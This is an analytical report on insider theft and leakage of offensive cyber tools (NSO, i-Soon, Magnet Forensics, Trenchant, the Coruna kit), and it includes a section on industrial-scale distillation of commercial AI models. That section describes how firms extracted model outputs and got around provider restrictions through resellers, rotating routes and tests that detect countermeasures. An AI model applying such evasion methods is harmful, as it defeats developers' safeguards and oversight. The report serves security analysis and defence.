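| Chrome on Android, July 2024 | NSO Group, May 2024 | The attackers had adapted NSO's exploit, and theirs worked on fewer versions of Chrome. |

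The vendors had used these exploits as zero-days. Apple and Google had fixed the flaws by the time of the Mongolian attacks, so the attacks worked only on phones without the updates. The delay was about two months in both cases.

Google does not know how the attackers got the exploits. *Using Exploits to Steal Exploits Is as Old as Time* (Uren, 2024) reports that Lecigne told TechCrunch the technical similarities made independent recreation unlikely, and that Russian services might have bought or stolen the exploits. NSO said that it does not sell to Russia. The attackers may have got the two exploits in different ways. Google thought the near-identical iPhone exploits strongly suggested a common author or supplier, which would fit a broker who sold the same exploit twice. The Chrome exploit looks more as if someone obtained a sample of NSO's version and rebuilt it for a narrower purpose.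 That sample could have come from an attacked phone, a theft at NSO or an intermediary.

So the Mongolian case shows that an exploit can be captured in use, because Google had caught NSO using the Chrome exploit in May 2024 and could compare the two versions, even though NSO controlled its servers. It does not prove that anyone else captured the exploit this way. Snake, a Russian spying program, shows how much a patient observer can learn. Uren describes how American agencies studied it for at least eight years on the networks of organisations it had infected. In 2023 they used what they had learned to send infected computers commands that made Snake overwrite parts of itself.

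### Models behind an interface

Leading AI companies mostly sell access to their strongest models through a website, an app or an API, and keep the weights on servers that they or their cloud partners run. In this respect a hosted model is safer than a hosted exploit, which has to be sent to its target, because customers can use the model without receiving the weights. A company that gives out copies loses this protection, and some weights have leaked through partners who had received them.

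The disadvantages of hosting also apply to AI companies. An AI company receives whatever its customers type, including business secrets. The weights have to be on machines that answer outside requests, so the company can't keep them offline.

But the model's answers do leave the servers, and they carry information about its abilities. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to someone else's model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Answers that show the reasoning steps are especially useful, because the new model can also learn how to reach a result. Distillation is also a normal research method that companies use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

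Distillation produces an imitation, a new model with different weights that learns only the behaviour the questions brought out. Its developer still needs computers, engineers and usually a fairly capable model to start from, whereas a thief who copies the weights gets the whole model at once. Distillation also takes many requests over a long period, which gives the original company a chance to notice and close accounts. But the company can't take back the answers it has already given, and the developer of the new model decides which safeguards that model has.

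### The September 2026 warning

The NSA, CISA and FBI described such campaigns in their September 2026 advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It said that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it directed them.

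According to the advisory, the firms used the ordinary interfaces, cloud providers and resellers that hide who the user is, so they did not need to break into the American companies' servers for this. They got around regional restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. When one route was blocked, automated systems switched to another. The firms also tested the quality of the answers to detect countermeasures.

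The agencies wrote that Moonshot drew heavily on Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model, and that Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 are recent, advanced models, so keeping the weights on their developers' servers had not kept the models' abilities out of competitors' training data.

Some of the advisory's details are weaker than its general finding. It says that DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models on data it had distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or may have combined several campaigns. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published for anyone to download, so using that model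 required no evasion. The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of the six firms' development work, which outsiders will find difficult to judge without knowing what else went into the training.

The agencies recommended that AI companies look for accounts that use far more than a normal subscriber would, or that reach their maximum usage as soon as they open. They also recommended that model developers, cloud providers and resellers compare what they see, since a campaign spread over many routes may look harmless on each one. Finally, they proposed that companies subtly alter answers when they suspect distillation, which makes the collected data less valuable. This could harm honest customers suspected by mistake, and the firms' quality tests are meant to catch that harm.

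## NSO Group, i-Soon and Magnet Forensics: staff who copy, leak or remember

NSO didn't hand its infection servers over to customers, but its own programmers still needed access to its products. In 2018 one of them copied source code and tried to sell it. Staff have also been suspected in two later cases. Internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, appeared online in 2024, and in 2026 the phone-unlocking company Magnet Forensics sued a former contractor over a published exploit. Only the NSO case has led to a conviction. Nobody has publicly established who leaked i-Soon's files, and Magnet's lawsuit was still at an early stage in late July 2026.

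### What the NSO programmer could reach

Most of the detail about the NSO theft comes from *כתב אישום* (2018), the redacted indictment by Israel's State Attorney's Office dated 28 June 2018. The defendant, whom the press later named as Yechiel Isakov, joined NSO in November 2017 as a senior programmer. His team automated the running and testing of the company's products, and he also fixed faults in that process.

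The job gave him access to NSO's servers, the tools stored there and the products' source code. Prosecutors noted that he did not directly need all of this for his work, but NSO gave the whole automation team the same permissions. As a result, someone could read the company's most valuable code within weeks of joining. This mistake is easy to make with a testing team because its work touches many products.

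When Isakov started, NSO told him not to take company information out of the office or connect an external drive without approval. It had also installed McAfee data loss prevention software, which blocked such drives.

### The disabled block and the dismissal meeting

On 12 February 2018, according to the indictment, Isakov searched the internet for ways to interfere with the McAfee software and then disabled its protection. The next morning he connected his own hard drive to his workstation. Prosecutors did not allege that he copied anything that day, and the published text does not explain why he did this. He may already have been planning a theft, or he may have wanted to use his drive without asking. The block had failed, and the indictment does not mention anyone at NSO noticing.

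Seventy-five days later, on 29 April, his manager called him in at about 11:30. The manager said the company was dissatisfied with his work and would hold a hearing on 2 May. Isakov went back to his desk with his access unchanged. At about 13:26 he connected the drive again and began copying from the servers. He finished at around 18:45 and left the building with the drive.

He took the source code of three products, the finished versions of two of them, and other information. The redactions hide the products' names, but Globes' *Fired employee tried to sell Israeli spy software for $50m* identified the stolen software as Pegasus. Source code is particularly useful to a thief because it allows "a full understanding of how the system operates", in the translation of the indictment quoted in Cox's *NSO Group Employee Allegedly Stole Company’s Powerful Spyware for Personal Profit*. Prosecutors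 valued what he took at hundreds of millions of dollars. NSO was worth at least $900 million at the time and had about 500 employees.

### How NSO found out

Isakov hid the drive under his mattress. He seems to have had no buyer in mind, because he searched Google on 12 and 27 May for how to sell such tools and who might want them. On 28 May he wrote through an anonymous email service to a person whose identity is redacted. He claimed to belong to a group of hackers that had broken into NSO. That story would have hidden both who he was and how he got the files. On 2 June he asked for $50 million in hard-to-trace cryptocurrencies.

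The recipient became suspicious and told NSO. Working with the company, he wrote back to ask exactly what was for sale, and Isakov sent a detailed list of products and versions. The recipient then raised the possibility of an exclusive deal. Police arrested Isakov on 5 June, 37 days after he copied the files.

NSO therefore learned of the theft from the intended buyer, at least 29 days after it happened. The company told Globes that it had been able to "quickly identify the breach", which is fair only if the time is counted from the buyer's report. Globes was harsher in a passage quoted by Naked Security's *Employee allegedly stole government spyware and hid it under his bed*: "All the warning lights turn on during the theft and no one does anything." The published indictment mentions no alarm and states that no employee or manager knew what Isakov was doing. Globes may have had another source,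 or may have been writing loosely; it also wrote that he held the files for three weeks, which does not fit the indictment's dates. If alarms did go off, NSO's detection worked and its response failed, which is a different lesson from a failure to detect the theft.

The recovery depended heavily on luck. Isakov had posed as a criminal and approached a stranger, who reported him. A buyer who wanted the code would have kept quiet, as the Russian broker who bought exploits from a manager at Trenchant did. Investigators concluded that Isakov had not passed the files to anyone else. They are probably right, given how clumsily he looked for a buyer, but seizing a drive cannot prove that no other copy exists.

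Isakov later pleaded guilty to stealing company assets and trying to sell them, according to Calcalist's *Former NSO Employee Pleads Guilty to Stealing and Attempting to Sell Spyware*. He received five years in prison under a plea bargain, which Ynet also reported. Prosecutors dropped the charges of endangering national security and of marketing defence technology without a licence. The plea establishes the theft and attempted sale, but the minute-by-minute timetable is still the prosecution's version, and no court tested the prosecutors' claim that a sale could have destroyed NSO and harmed Israel's security.

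Globes also complained that Israeli defence companies investigate applicants in depth, while high-tech companies hire people with almost no checks. Stricter vetting may be sensible for a company like NSO, but the published facts don't suggest it would have excluded Isakov, whose known misconduct began three months after he joined.

### i-Soon: what the files contained

i-Soon, also known as Anxun, sells hacking tools and services to the Chinese state. Its customers include the Ministry of Public Security, the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army, according to research by the security company SentinelOne that IT World Canada reported. In February 2024 an anonymous account published more than 500 of i-Soon's documents on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

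The French information security association OSSIR (2024) found product documentation, employee chats, public contract bids, pay scales and raw data stolen by i-Soon in the i-Soon archive, but no source code. Someone who downloaded the archive could read about i-Soon's spyware but could not simply run it, whereas the Hacking Team archive had given criminals working exploits within days.

i-Soon's main loss was secrecy about its work and its customers. Recorded Future's *Attributing I-SOON* (2024) used the files to connect the company to several hacking groups that researchers already knew under names such as RedAlpha and RedHotel. The files also revealed thefts of telecommunications data that could help track individuals. HarfangLab, a French security company, placed i-Soon in a wider market of private Chinese firms that hack for hire.

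OSSIR warned that somebody could have altered or removed documents before publishing the archive, and that the sales material may have been untruthful to begin with. HarfangLab found, for example, that early reports had exaggerated i-Soon's ability to influence social media. But much of the archive matched what researchers had learned independently. Two i-Soon employees told the Associated Press that the company and Chinese police were investigating how the files had got out, which suggests the files were genuine.

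In March 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges that supported the general picture from the leaked files. The defendants were two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security and eight i-Soon employees, including the chief executive, Wu Haibo. According to the indictment, i-Soon charged its government customers between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. These are allegations, and investigators may have drawn partly on the leaked files, so the indictment may not be wholly independent confirmation. The charges concerned i-Soon's hacking and did not establish who leaked its documents.

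### Why analysts suspected an employee

The chats gave an obvious reason to suspect the staff. Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) describes low morale and a fairly toxic workplace, where employees told their bosses how much they had just lost gambling on their phones at work. The China analyst Mei Danowski thought a disgruntled employee had probably leaked the files. She argued that the leaker must have planned it, because nobody could have gathered so much material at once, and noted that the files came out on the first working day after the Chinese New Year holiday.

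Dakota Cary of SentinelOne reached the same conclusion. Researchers at the security company Malwarebytes also thought the leaker was probably a disgruntled employee. Cary noted that someone had registered the email account behind the GitHub profile on 15 January, a month before the leak. OSSIR mentions another account, possibly related, that is even older.

This evidence is weaker than the agreement suggests. Low morale gives much of the workforce a motive, so it doesn't help identify any one person. The early registration is good evidence of planning, but outsiders also plan, as Fisher did before breaching Hacking Team.

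The holiday argument depends on which date is used for the leak. Recorded Future dates it to 18 February, when China returned to work. But Infosecurity Magazine's *I-Soon GitHub Leak* reports that the account began uploading on 16 February, before the holiday ended. Either an employee or an intruder might have chosen that moment because staff were away.

OSSIR said the i-Soon leaker could have been a competitor, a disgruntled employee or a foreign state. *The I-Soon Data Leak + Disruption, Disruption Everywhere* (Uren and Cimpanu, 2024) attributed the leak only to "an unknown individual or entity". An insider still seems most likely, given the chats and the absence of any known break-in, although a similar suspicion at Hacking Team proved groundless.

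No public account describes any warning to i-Soon before the upload. If the January registration was part of the plan, the company had at least a month to detect it. GitHub no longer hosts the files, but researchers had already copied and analysed them.

### Magnet Forensics: the allegations

The Canadian company Magnet Forensics sells GrayKey, a tool police use to unlock iPhones. On 7 July 2026 it sued Mario Del Gaudio, an exploit engineer, and the Spanish company Paradigm Shift Technology in federal court in Atlanta. The suit concerns usbliter8, an exploit that Paradigm Shift published on its blog on 18 June.

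The exploit attacks the first code that an iPhone runs when it starts, before the operating system loads. It affects Apple's A12 and A13 chips, which are in phones such as the iPhone XR and the iPhone 11. This code is in read-only memory on the chip, so no software update can fix it. The attacker must have the phone in hand, as police normally do once they have seized it.

9to5Mac's *New lawsuit alleges unpatchable Apple chip exploit was developed using stolen trade* (2026) quotes the main allegations. Del Gaudio worked at Magnet on a placement from November 2023 to November 2024. Magnet assigned him to one of its most sensitive projects, a zero-day method of getting into iPhones known internally as "MSG". He later became affiliated with Paradigm Shift, which then published what Magnet calls "in substance, the same capability". Magnet says it has proof linking him directly to the publication,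 and that Paradigm Shift ignored several letters demanding that it remove the post.

The complaint also alleges that Del Gaudio broke his contract, according to The Star's *iPhone hacking firm sues ex-worker over alleged theft of secrets*. Magnet told the court that the disclosure had caused "irreparable harm" and had alerted Apple, which might now be able to fix the flaw. The claim about a fix is odd because the flaw is in read-only code, although Apple can avoid the same mistake in new chips and may find ways to limit what an intruder can do afterward. Magnet's clearest loss is exclusivity, since customers had been paying for access that few others could offer and any competitor could now download a working example.

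### The defendants' position and the judge's order

The Star reported that Del Gaudio, his lawyer and Paradigm Shift did not immediately respond to questions about the lawsuit. But before Magnet sued, Paradigm Shift had published *Introducing usbliter8* (2026), which describes the flaw as "discovered and exploited by our team". The company's stated reasons for publishing were to document the effects of such hardware flaws and to show that fairly recent chips still contain them. It advised owners of affected devices to move to newer ones, and said at the time that it had coordinated the disclosure with Apple.

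These statements contradict Magnet's claim about where the research came from, but they do not address Del Gaudio's part in it. Both companies could also have found the flaw independently, since several teams search the same Apple chips for the same kind of weakness. That explanation would be easier to believe if Del Gaudio had played no part in Paradigm Shift's work.

On 21 July Judge Victoria Calvert ordered Paradigm Shift to take down the post, the code and related materials, according to Cult of Mac's *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline*. She refused to let Magnet search the defendants' computers and accounts immediately, ruling that this should wait for discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence. She also remarked that Del Gaudio may not have needed to copy any files, because he may have remembered how the exploit worked.

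Her remark affects what Magnet has to prove. If Del Gaudio had copied files, his devices or Magnet's logs might contain traces of the transfer. If he remembered the method, a search of his computers might find only work he did after leaving. Magnet would then have to rely on the similarity between the two exploits, his access to the first and his involvement in the second.

An emergency order does not establish whether the allegations are true. Cult of Mac reported in late July that the case was far from over and that it was still unresolved whether the code had been copied or remembered. The order came 33 days after publication, which gave others ample time to save the code.

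As far as the published reports show, the blog post itself alerted Magnet, about 19 months after Del Gaudio had left.

### Dismissal and departure as moments of risk

The NSO case shows how dangerous a dismissal can be. Isakov began copying less than two hours after his manager told him about the hearing. He needed notice to prepare, but not access to NSO's source code in the meantime. The company chose when to tell him, so it could have restricted his account and checked his workstation first. A check might have found the disabled protection. The manager would have had to tell security staff about the meeting in advance, and the indictment mentions no such step.

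Cutting off Isakov's access at dismissal would still have left him months in which to copy the code. He got round the drive block in February, when he already had access to the code and, as far as anyone has shown, no reason to expect dismissal. If he had copied everything then, closing his account in April would have been too late. An employee who expects to lose the job or intends to resign can also copy files before the company has any reason to act.

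Resentment would be hard to use as a warning sign of theft. According to Globes, the State Attorney's Office said that employees in several recent Israeli data thefts had acted for money or out of bitterness towards their employers. But the i-Soon chats suggest that many people there were unhappy, and at most a few of them leaked anything. A company that treated every complaint as a sign of theft would mostly investigate innocent people and probably give them another grievance.

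If Magnet's allegations are correct, Del Gaudio's knowledge was still valuable to a competitor more than a year and a half after he left. Closing his accounts promptly would have stopped him from taking files but would not have removed what he had learned.

### Copying, publishing and remembering

Copying is the easiest of the three problems to detect, because the files have to move. Isakov had to disable a protection, attach a drive and transfer data for hours, and each step gave NSO a chance to notice. A thief who wants money then has to approach a buyer, which risks exposure again. NSO didn't notice the copying, but it benefited from the exposure when Isakov looked for a buyer.

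A leaker who publishes files needs no buyer, so nobody receives an offer and reports it. The damaging material may also be outside the part of the company that security staff guard most closely. i-Soon's bids, chats and pay scales were ordinary office documents, and strict limits on source code access would not have protected them. The company learns of the loss when everyone else does, and removing the files from one website does not recover the copies.

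When someone remembers a method, there may be no transfer to detect. Blocking drives doesn't stop an engineer who can rebuild an exploit from memory, though it can help against someone trying to take model weights. Employers can limit how many people learn a method, and can use contracts and lawsuits against those who later disclose it. But a court then has to separate the employer's secret from the general skill that an engineer is allowed to take to the next job. Suing also requires the employer to disclose some information about the secret. In its complaint, Magnet publicly stated that it had been using the flaw to get its customers into iPhones.

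## Trenchant: the manager who sold the company's exploits

NSO's thief was a programmer who had joined five months earlier and expected to lose his job. Peter Williams, by contrast, had worked for about six years at Trenchant, an American-owned exploit maker, and one of its predecessors when he began selling the company's tools in 2022. Over the next three years he sold eight of them to a Russian broker, while Trenchant promoted him to general manager. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, so the outline of the case is undisputed. The harm he did is harder to judge, partly because the court received the main evidence about it under seal.

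### Trenchant and Williams

Trenchant finds flaws in phones, browsers and other software and sells exploits for them to the United States and a few close allies. It grew out of two Australian firms, Azimuth Security and Linchpin Labs, which the American defence contractor L3Harris bought in 2018. Azimuth had made the tool the FBI used in 2016 to unlock the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers, according to *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, published in journalist Kim Zetter's Zero Day. Her reports are the fullest public account of the case.

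Williams had a similar background to Trenchant's customers. He worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from around 2007 to the mid-2010s (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). His team examined security products before the government allowed them onto classified networks. By 2016 he had moved to one of the firms that became Trenchant, reportedly Linchpin Labs. He transferred to Trenchant's Washington office in July 2023 and became general manager in October 2024.

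An intelligence agency had presumably vetted Williams closely, and his colleagues had known him for years, so the lax vetting that Globes criticised after the NSO theft doesn't explain this case. Vetting assesses a person at one moment, and Williams's wife told the court that he began to change about four years after he joined the company.

Williams told the court that he had been suffering from anxiety, burnout and depression and had been short of money. Prosecutors answered that he had earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant between 2022 and 2025 and simply wanted a more luxurious life. Both accounts may be partly true, but neither points to a warning sign that the company could easily have used. Plenty of managers are exhausted. And Williams earned more than $775,000 in 2024, so his colleagues had little reason to wonder how he could afford a Porsche. (He also bought cheaper luxuries.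 Seven of the 22 watches on the forfeiture list in the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025) are replicas.)

### How the exploits crossed the air gap

Trenchant kept its sensitive code on an air-gapped network, which had no connection to the internet. Hacking Team had also separated its source code from its office network, but its administrators connected the two, and Fisher used that connection. Trenchant's separation held up better, and nothing published on the case suggests that an outsider broke in.

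Williams had what prosecutors called "super user" access to this network, which let him view all its activity, logs and data, including the hacking tools. According to the statement of facts accompanying his plea, as described in Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), he copied exploits from the network onto a portable hard drive in both Sydney and Washington. He then moved the files to a personal computer, removed anything that pointed to him or Trenchant, and sent them to the buyer through encrypted channels. He reportedly lived in Sydney until mid-2023, so the earliest copying probably took place there.

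An air gap blocks attacks and transfers over the internet, but it doesn't stop a person from walking out with a drive. Strict login checks would not have kept Williams away from the files either, nor would need-to-know rules as long as the company exempted him from them. These controls exclude people who lack permission, and he had permission to see everything.

Trenchant's monitoring didn't catch Williams. He later told the FBI that an insider could copy files to a phone or external drive without setting off the company's detection systems. He could read the logs, so he was well placed to know. Whether he altered them is not public, but he may not have needed to. If a manager routinely opens the company's products, another log entry of him doing so is unlikely to alarm anybody.

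NSO had installed software to block external drives, and Isakov had to disable it before he could copy anything. Zetter mentions no such block at Trenchant. If there was one, Williams's access rights may have let him get around it.

It is also unclear why a manager needed access to everything. He may have kept access that he once needed for technical work. He told the FBI that he had recognised "code he wrote and sold" in another broker's hands, and Zetter infers that he may have written some of the stolen code himself. Two-person control over copying would have forced him to involve a colleague or find another method, however senior he was.

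### Thirty months before the first alert

Williams contacted the Russian buyer in April 2022 from an anonymous email account under the name John Taylor. Trenchant did not learn that it had lost anything until October 2024, 30 months later.

| Date | Event | Months since first sale |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Williams agrees to sell the first tool for about $240,000. | 0 |
| December 2023 | He signs a contract for $2 million for another. | 20 |
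| October 2024 | The FBI alerts Trenchant. Williams, newly promoted, oversees the internal inquiry. | 30 |
| November 2024 | Trenchant gives its findings to the FBI, which begins its own investigation. | 31 |
| February 2025 | Williams suspends a developer, whom Trenchant later dismisses. | 34 |
| June 2025 | Williams sells the eighth tool for $500,000. | 38 |
| 2 July 2025 | He meets FBI agents for a voluntary interview. | 39 |
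| 6 August 2025 | Agents confront him with evidence and he confesses. | 40 |

Williams sold Trenchant's exploits for two and a half years before the company had any known reason to look for a thief, and then for another eight months. By comparison, Fisher was inside Hacking Team's network for 44 days, and NSO recovered its files 37 days after Isakov copied them.

Trenchant learned of the theft because someone had put its stolen code up for sale. The FBI told the company that a foreign broker had some of the code, and Trenchant confirmed that a vendor outside the United States was selling a component of one of its products.

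We don't know how many tools Trenchant had lost by October 2024. The charging document gives a single period, April 2022 to June 2025, for the first seven tools, and the press has reported sale dates for only three of the eight. Williams sold at least two before the alert and at least one after it.

### The inquiry that Williams oversaw

Trenchant opened an internal inquiry as soon as it confirmed the leak. A trusted company investigator did the work under Williams's supervision. The inquiry concluded that nobody had compromised the secure network, apart from a former employee who had "improperly accessed the internet from an air-gapped device", according to the court document that Zetter quotes.

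That conclusion may have been correct in a narrow sense, since no intruder had broken in and Williams did not need to compromise a network he was entitled to use. But an inquiry into how the code got out also had to examine the people with legitimate access, and Williams, who had the widest access, was in charge of the inquiry.

There is no public evidence that Williams steered the investigator away from himself, and he may not have needed to. An investigator is unlikely to start by asking for the general manager's drives and login history, particularly when the general manager will receive the results. Williams would also have known which leads the inquiry was following and could have adjusted his behaviour.

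Trenchant had no specific reason to suspect its new general manager in October 2024. But L3Harris owned Trenchant and took part in the November meeting with the FBI, so it could have appointed an investigator from outside Trenchant who reported only to L3Harris. The investigation would then have covered everyone with access to the leaked component, without anyone having to accuse the general manager.

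In February 2025, Trenchant called one of its developers to the London office for what he expected to be a team-building exercise. Instead, Williams told him over a video call that the company suspected him of working for another firm and was suspending him. Trenchant seized his electronic devices and later dismissed him. The developer told TechCrunch that Williams never gave him a reason, and that he learned from colleagues that the company suspected him of stealing exploits for the Chrome browser.

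The developer denied this, saying he had worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to any for Chrome. If he was right, a list of people who could open the missing files should have cleared him and would have included Williams.

Prosecutors said that Williams stood by while a subordinate took the blame for what he had done. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* raises the possibility that he deliberately directed suspicion at the developer. The court papers Zetter examined did not address this, and it is not clear that the tools Williams sold included any Chrome exploits. The public record does show that Williams personally told the developer about the suspension, knowing the developer was not the thief.

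Hacking Team's founder had also accused the wrong people, five former employees. He seems to have believed his accusation, but Williams cannot have believed his own, at least about the stolen tools. In both cases, the people accused had less power than the person accusing them.

### A sale during the FBI's investigation

Williams kept selling tools after the FBI had opened its own investigation. In June 2025 he signed a contract for an eighth tool and sent the code to the buyer within the month. Days later, on 2 July, he met with FBI agents who wanted to know how the earlier tools had leaked.

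He told them that the most likely method was for someone with access to the secure network to download files onto a phone or an external drive. When he confessed five weeks later, he said he had done it this way. His answer had done little to expose him, since the agents would probably have considered a portable drive anyway.

The agents interviewed him again on 6 August at Trenchant's Washington office, while other agents prepared to search his home. For about an hour he pretended to know nothing useful. The agents then showed him receipts for the cryptocurrency payments, copies of his contracts with the buyer, and evidence that he had used the anonymous email accounts. He confessed, and Trenchant dismissed him the same day.

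All the evidence on that list concerns the sale rather than the copying. The FBI may also have had logs from Trenchant's network, but nobody has said so publicly. As with Isakov, selling exposed the thief. The FBI could follow payments and correspondence that Trenchant had no power to examine, in an investigation Williams could not supervise.

The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* adds that Williams's transactions with the broker continued even after the FBI had interviewed him. The known dates suggest that these transactions were payments rather than another theft. He had delivered the eighth tool before the July interview, transferred the first payment for it to one of his bank accounts in August, and was expecting the last one in September.

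Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced Williams on 24 February 2026 to 87 months in prison, a little over seven years. Prosecutors had asked for nine years. The charges were two counts of stealing trade secrets, not espionage. His lawyer argued that prosecutors had no evidence he knew or intended that the broker would pass the tools to the Russian government, and that they would have brought more serious charges if they had. The argument is fair about his intent but does little to excuse the risk he took, because the broker openly advertised itself as a supplier to the Russian government.

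### What Williams received and what Trenchant lost

Williams signed as John Taylor, with a separate contract for each tool. The three publicly known prices are about $240,000 for the first tool, $2 million for the one he sold in December 2023, and $500,000 for the last. The eight contracts were worth more than $4 million in total, of which he collected about $1.3 million.

The gap arose because the broker paid in stages. It made an initial payment after confirming that a tool worked, and promised more if the tool kept working. Some of the money was for support, and one contract provided for at least three months of it at $10,000 a month. Williams could also earn more by supplying a new version after a software maker fixed the flaw that the old one exploited.

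These terms made the thefts more like a subscription, because a seller who still works at the company may be able to take each repaired version too. Trenchant's developers could then have been maintaining the Russian buyer's copy without knowing it. How often Williams supplied such updates is not public, but the contracts gave him a continuing financial reason to keep his job and his access.

Prosecutors put Trenchant's loss at $35 million. The figure seems to have come from Williams himself, who told the FBI that just two of the eight tools, the first and the third, were worth about that much. When Williams pleaded guilty, the US attorney in Washington said in the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* that his conduct had caused "over $35 million of loss". Prosecutors then asked the court to make him repay $35 million.

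A senior manager would have known roughly what his company charged, so the estimate deserves some weight. But it is an estimate of value, given in an interview by a man whom agents had just caught, and it leaves out six tools. How much revenue Trenchant lost isn't clear. Its customers may have kept buying a tool they didn't know had leaked, but a leak that led to a patch could have eliminated years of sales.

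Trenchant and L3Harris gave the court sealed statements about the damage, and the judge scheduled a closed hearing on restitution for May 2026. The court cancelled the hearing and ordered Williams to pay the two companies $10 million, Zero Day reported. With the $1.3 million he already owed under his plea agreement, the total came to $11.3 million, less than a third of what prosecutors had sought. The Zero Day report gives no reason for the lower amount.

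Even $10 million is more than seven times what Williams received, so a company can't assume that obtaining a file worth tens of millions will take a bribe of similar size. Williams approached the buyer himself, so no bribe was needed. The price he accepted reflected what he wanted and what the broker offered rather than what Trenchant had spent.

### Operation Zero and the resale of the tools

The court papers did not name the buyer. On the day of the sentencing, the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network* (2026) confirmed that the buyer was the Russian broker Operation Zero. Official statements still did not name Trenchant, but press reports did, including Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber* (2026).

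Sergey Zelenyuk has run Operation Zero from St Petersburg since 2021. The company buys exploits for widely used software, including American operating systems and encrypted messaging apps. It says it sells only to customers in non-NATO countries. According to the Treasury Department, it has tried to sell exploits to foreign intelligence agencies and to develop its own spyware. It has also worked on methods for extracting sensitive data that people upload to AI applications such as large language models.

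Prosecutors said Williams chose Operation Zero because it paid the most. In September 2023, Operation Zero announced it was raising its prices for some phone exploits to between $200,000 and $20 million. His $2 million contract followed about ten weeks later, and the court document describes the price as consistent with that offer. The announcement therefore gave an employee with access to phone exploits a rough idea of what he could ask for them.

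Once Operation Zero had the tools, neither Williams nor Trenchant controlled where they went. Williams noticed that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians, and he sold at least one more tool afterward. This may be the foreign broker that prompted the FBI's alert to Trenchant, although Zetter's reports do not connect the two. Treasury says Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user" but does not identify the customer. Williams's lawyer said he had chosen the tools he thought least likely to cause harm. Even if he did, he could hardly predict what the final users would do without knowing who they were.

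The US government sanctioned Zelenyuk, Operation Zero and several associates. One of them, Oleg Kucherov, is a suspected member of Trickbot, a criminal group that has attacked American hospitals with ransomware. Another, Azizjon Mamashoyev, created a second exploit brokerage that operates in the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan. Treasury says both men had worked with Operation Zero but does not say that either received Trenchant's tools.

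The sanctions freeze any property these people and companies have in the United States and generally bar Americans from dealing with them. The State Department also sanctioned Zelenyuk, Operation Zero and a company Zelenyuk controls in the Emirates under a law against the theft of American trade secrets. These three were the law's first targets, according to the Treasury Department. The sanctions may make payments harder and discourage some sellers. But Zelenyuk had probably set up the Emirati company partly to get around existing sanctions on Russian bank accounts, according to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). And buyers already had the copies Operation Zero had sold.

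### The Coruna iPhone kit

On 3 March 2026, a week after the sanctions, Google described an iPhone exploit kit that had passed through at least three groups of users. Its developers had apparently named it Coruna. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) reports that the kit contained 23 exploits in five full chains, which together could take over iPhones running iOS versions released from September 2019 to December 2023. When somebody opened a web page containing the kit, the kit identified the phone's model and software version and chose suitable exploits.

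Google first captured parts of Coruna in February 2025, when a customer of an unnamed surveillance vendor was using it against carefully selected targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group placed the same exploits on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of shops and industrial suppliers. The websites delivered the exploits only to selected iPhone users in one area.

Toward the end of 2025, Google found the kit on many fake Chinese financial websites. The criminals behind these sites had dropped the geographical limit and attacked visitors anywhere. Their version looked for cryptocurrency wallets and for notes containing phrases such as "bank account", which surveillance vendors' customers don't usually want. SecurityWeek's *Nation-State iOS Exploit Kit ‘Coruna’ Found Powering Global Attacks* reports that the phone security company iVerify independently found and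 analysed the kit.

In January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw Coruna, Apple fixed the newest of the browser flaws that the kit used to get into phones, so up-to-date phones were safe from it. But criminals who attack everyone who visits a website need only some visitors to have old software, so an exploit that is worth little to an intelligence agency can still help them steal from people.

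Google could not explain how the kit had moved between these groups. It suggested there was an active second-hand market for exploits, which would fit what happened to Trenchant's tools but does not establish that Coruna was one of them.

### Did Trenchant build Coruna?

The most direct evidence comes from two former L3Harris employees, who told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed Coruna, at least in part. Both knew the company's iPhone hacking tools, according to an extract in Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). They spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't assess how closely they worked on the kit or whether they had a grievance. But L3Harris employees would be among the few people able to recognise it, and the two gave the same account.

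Other evidence points to the United States or a close ally without identifying a company. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of iVerify, told WIRED that Coruna had cost millions of dollars to develop and resembled other tools publicly attributed to the US government. Google found that the code contained extensive comments in native English. A developer could write misleading comments, and an English speaker could work for almost anybody, but both findings are what one would expect if Trenchant wrote the kit.

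Kaspersky (2026) linked Coruna to Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign the company had revealed in June 2023. In that campaign, an unknown attacker targeted the iPhones of dozens of Kaspersky employees. Coruna used two of the same flaws. This alone proved little. Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, explains that the details of those flaws had become public and that other researchers had built exploits for them without seeing the original code.

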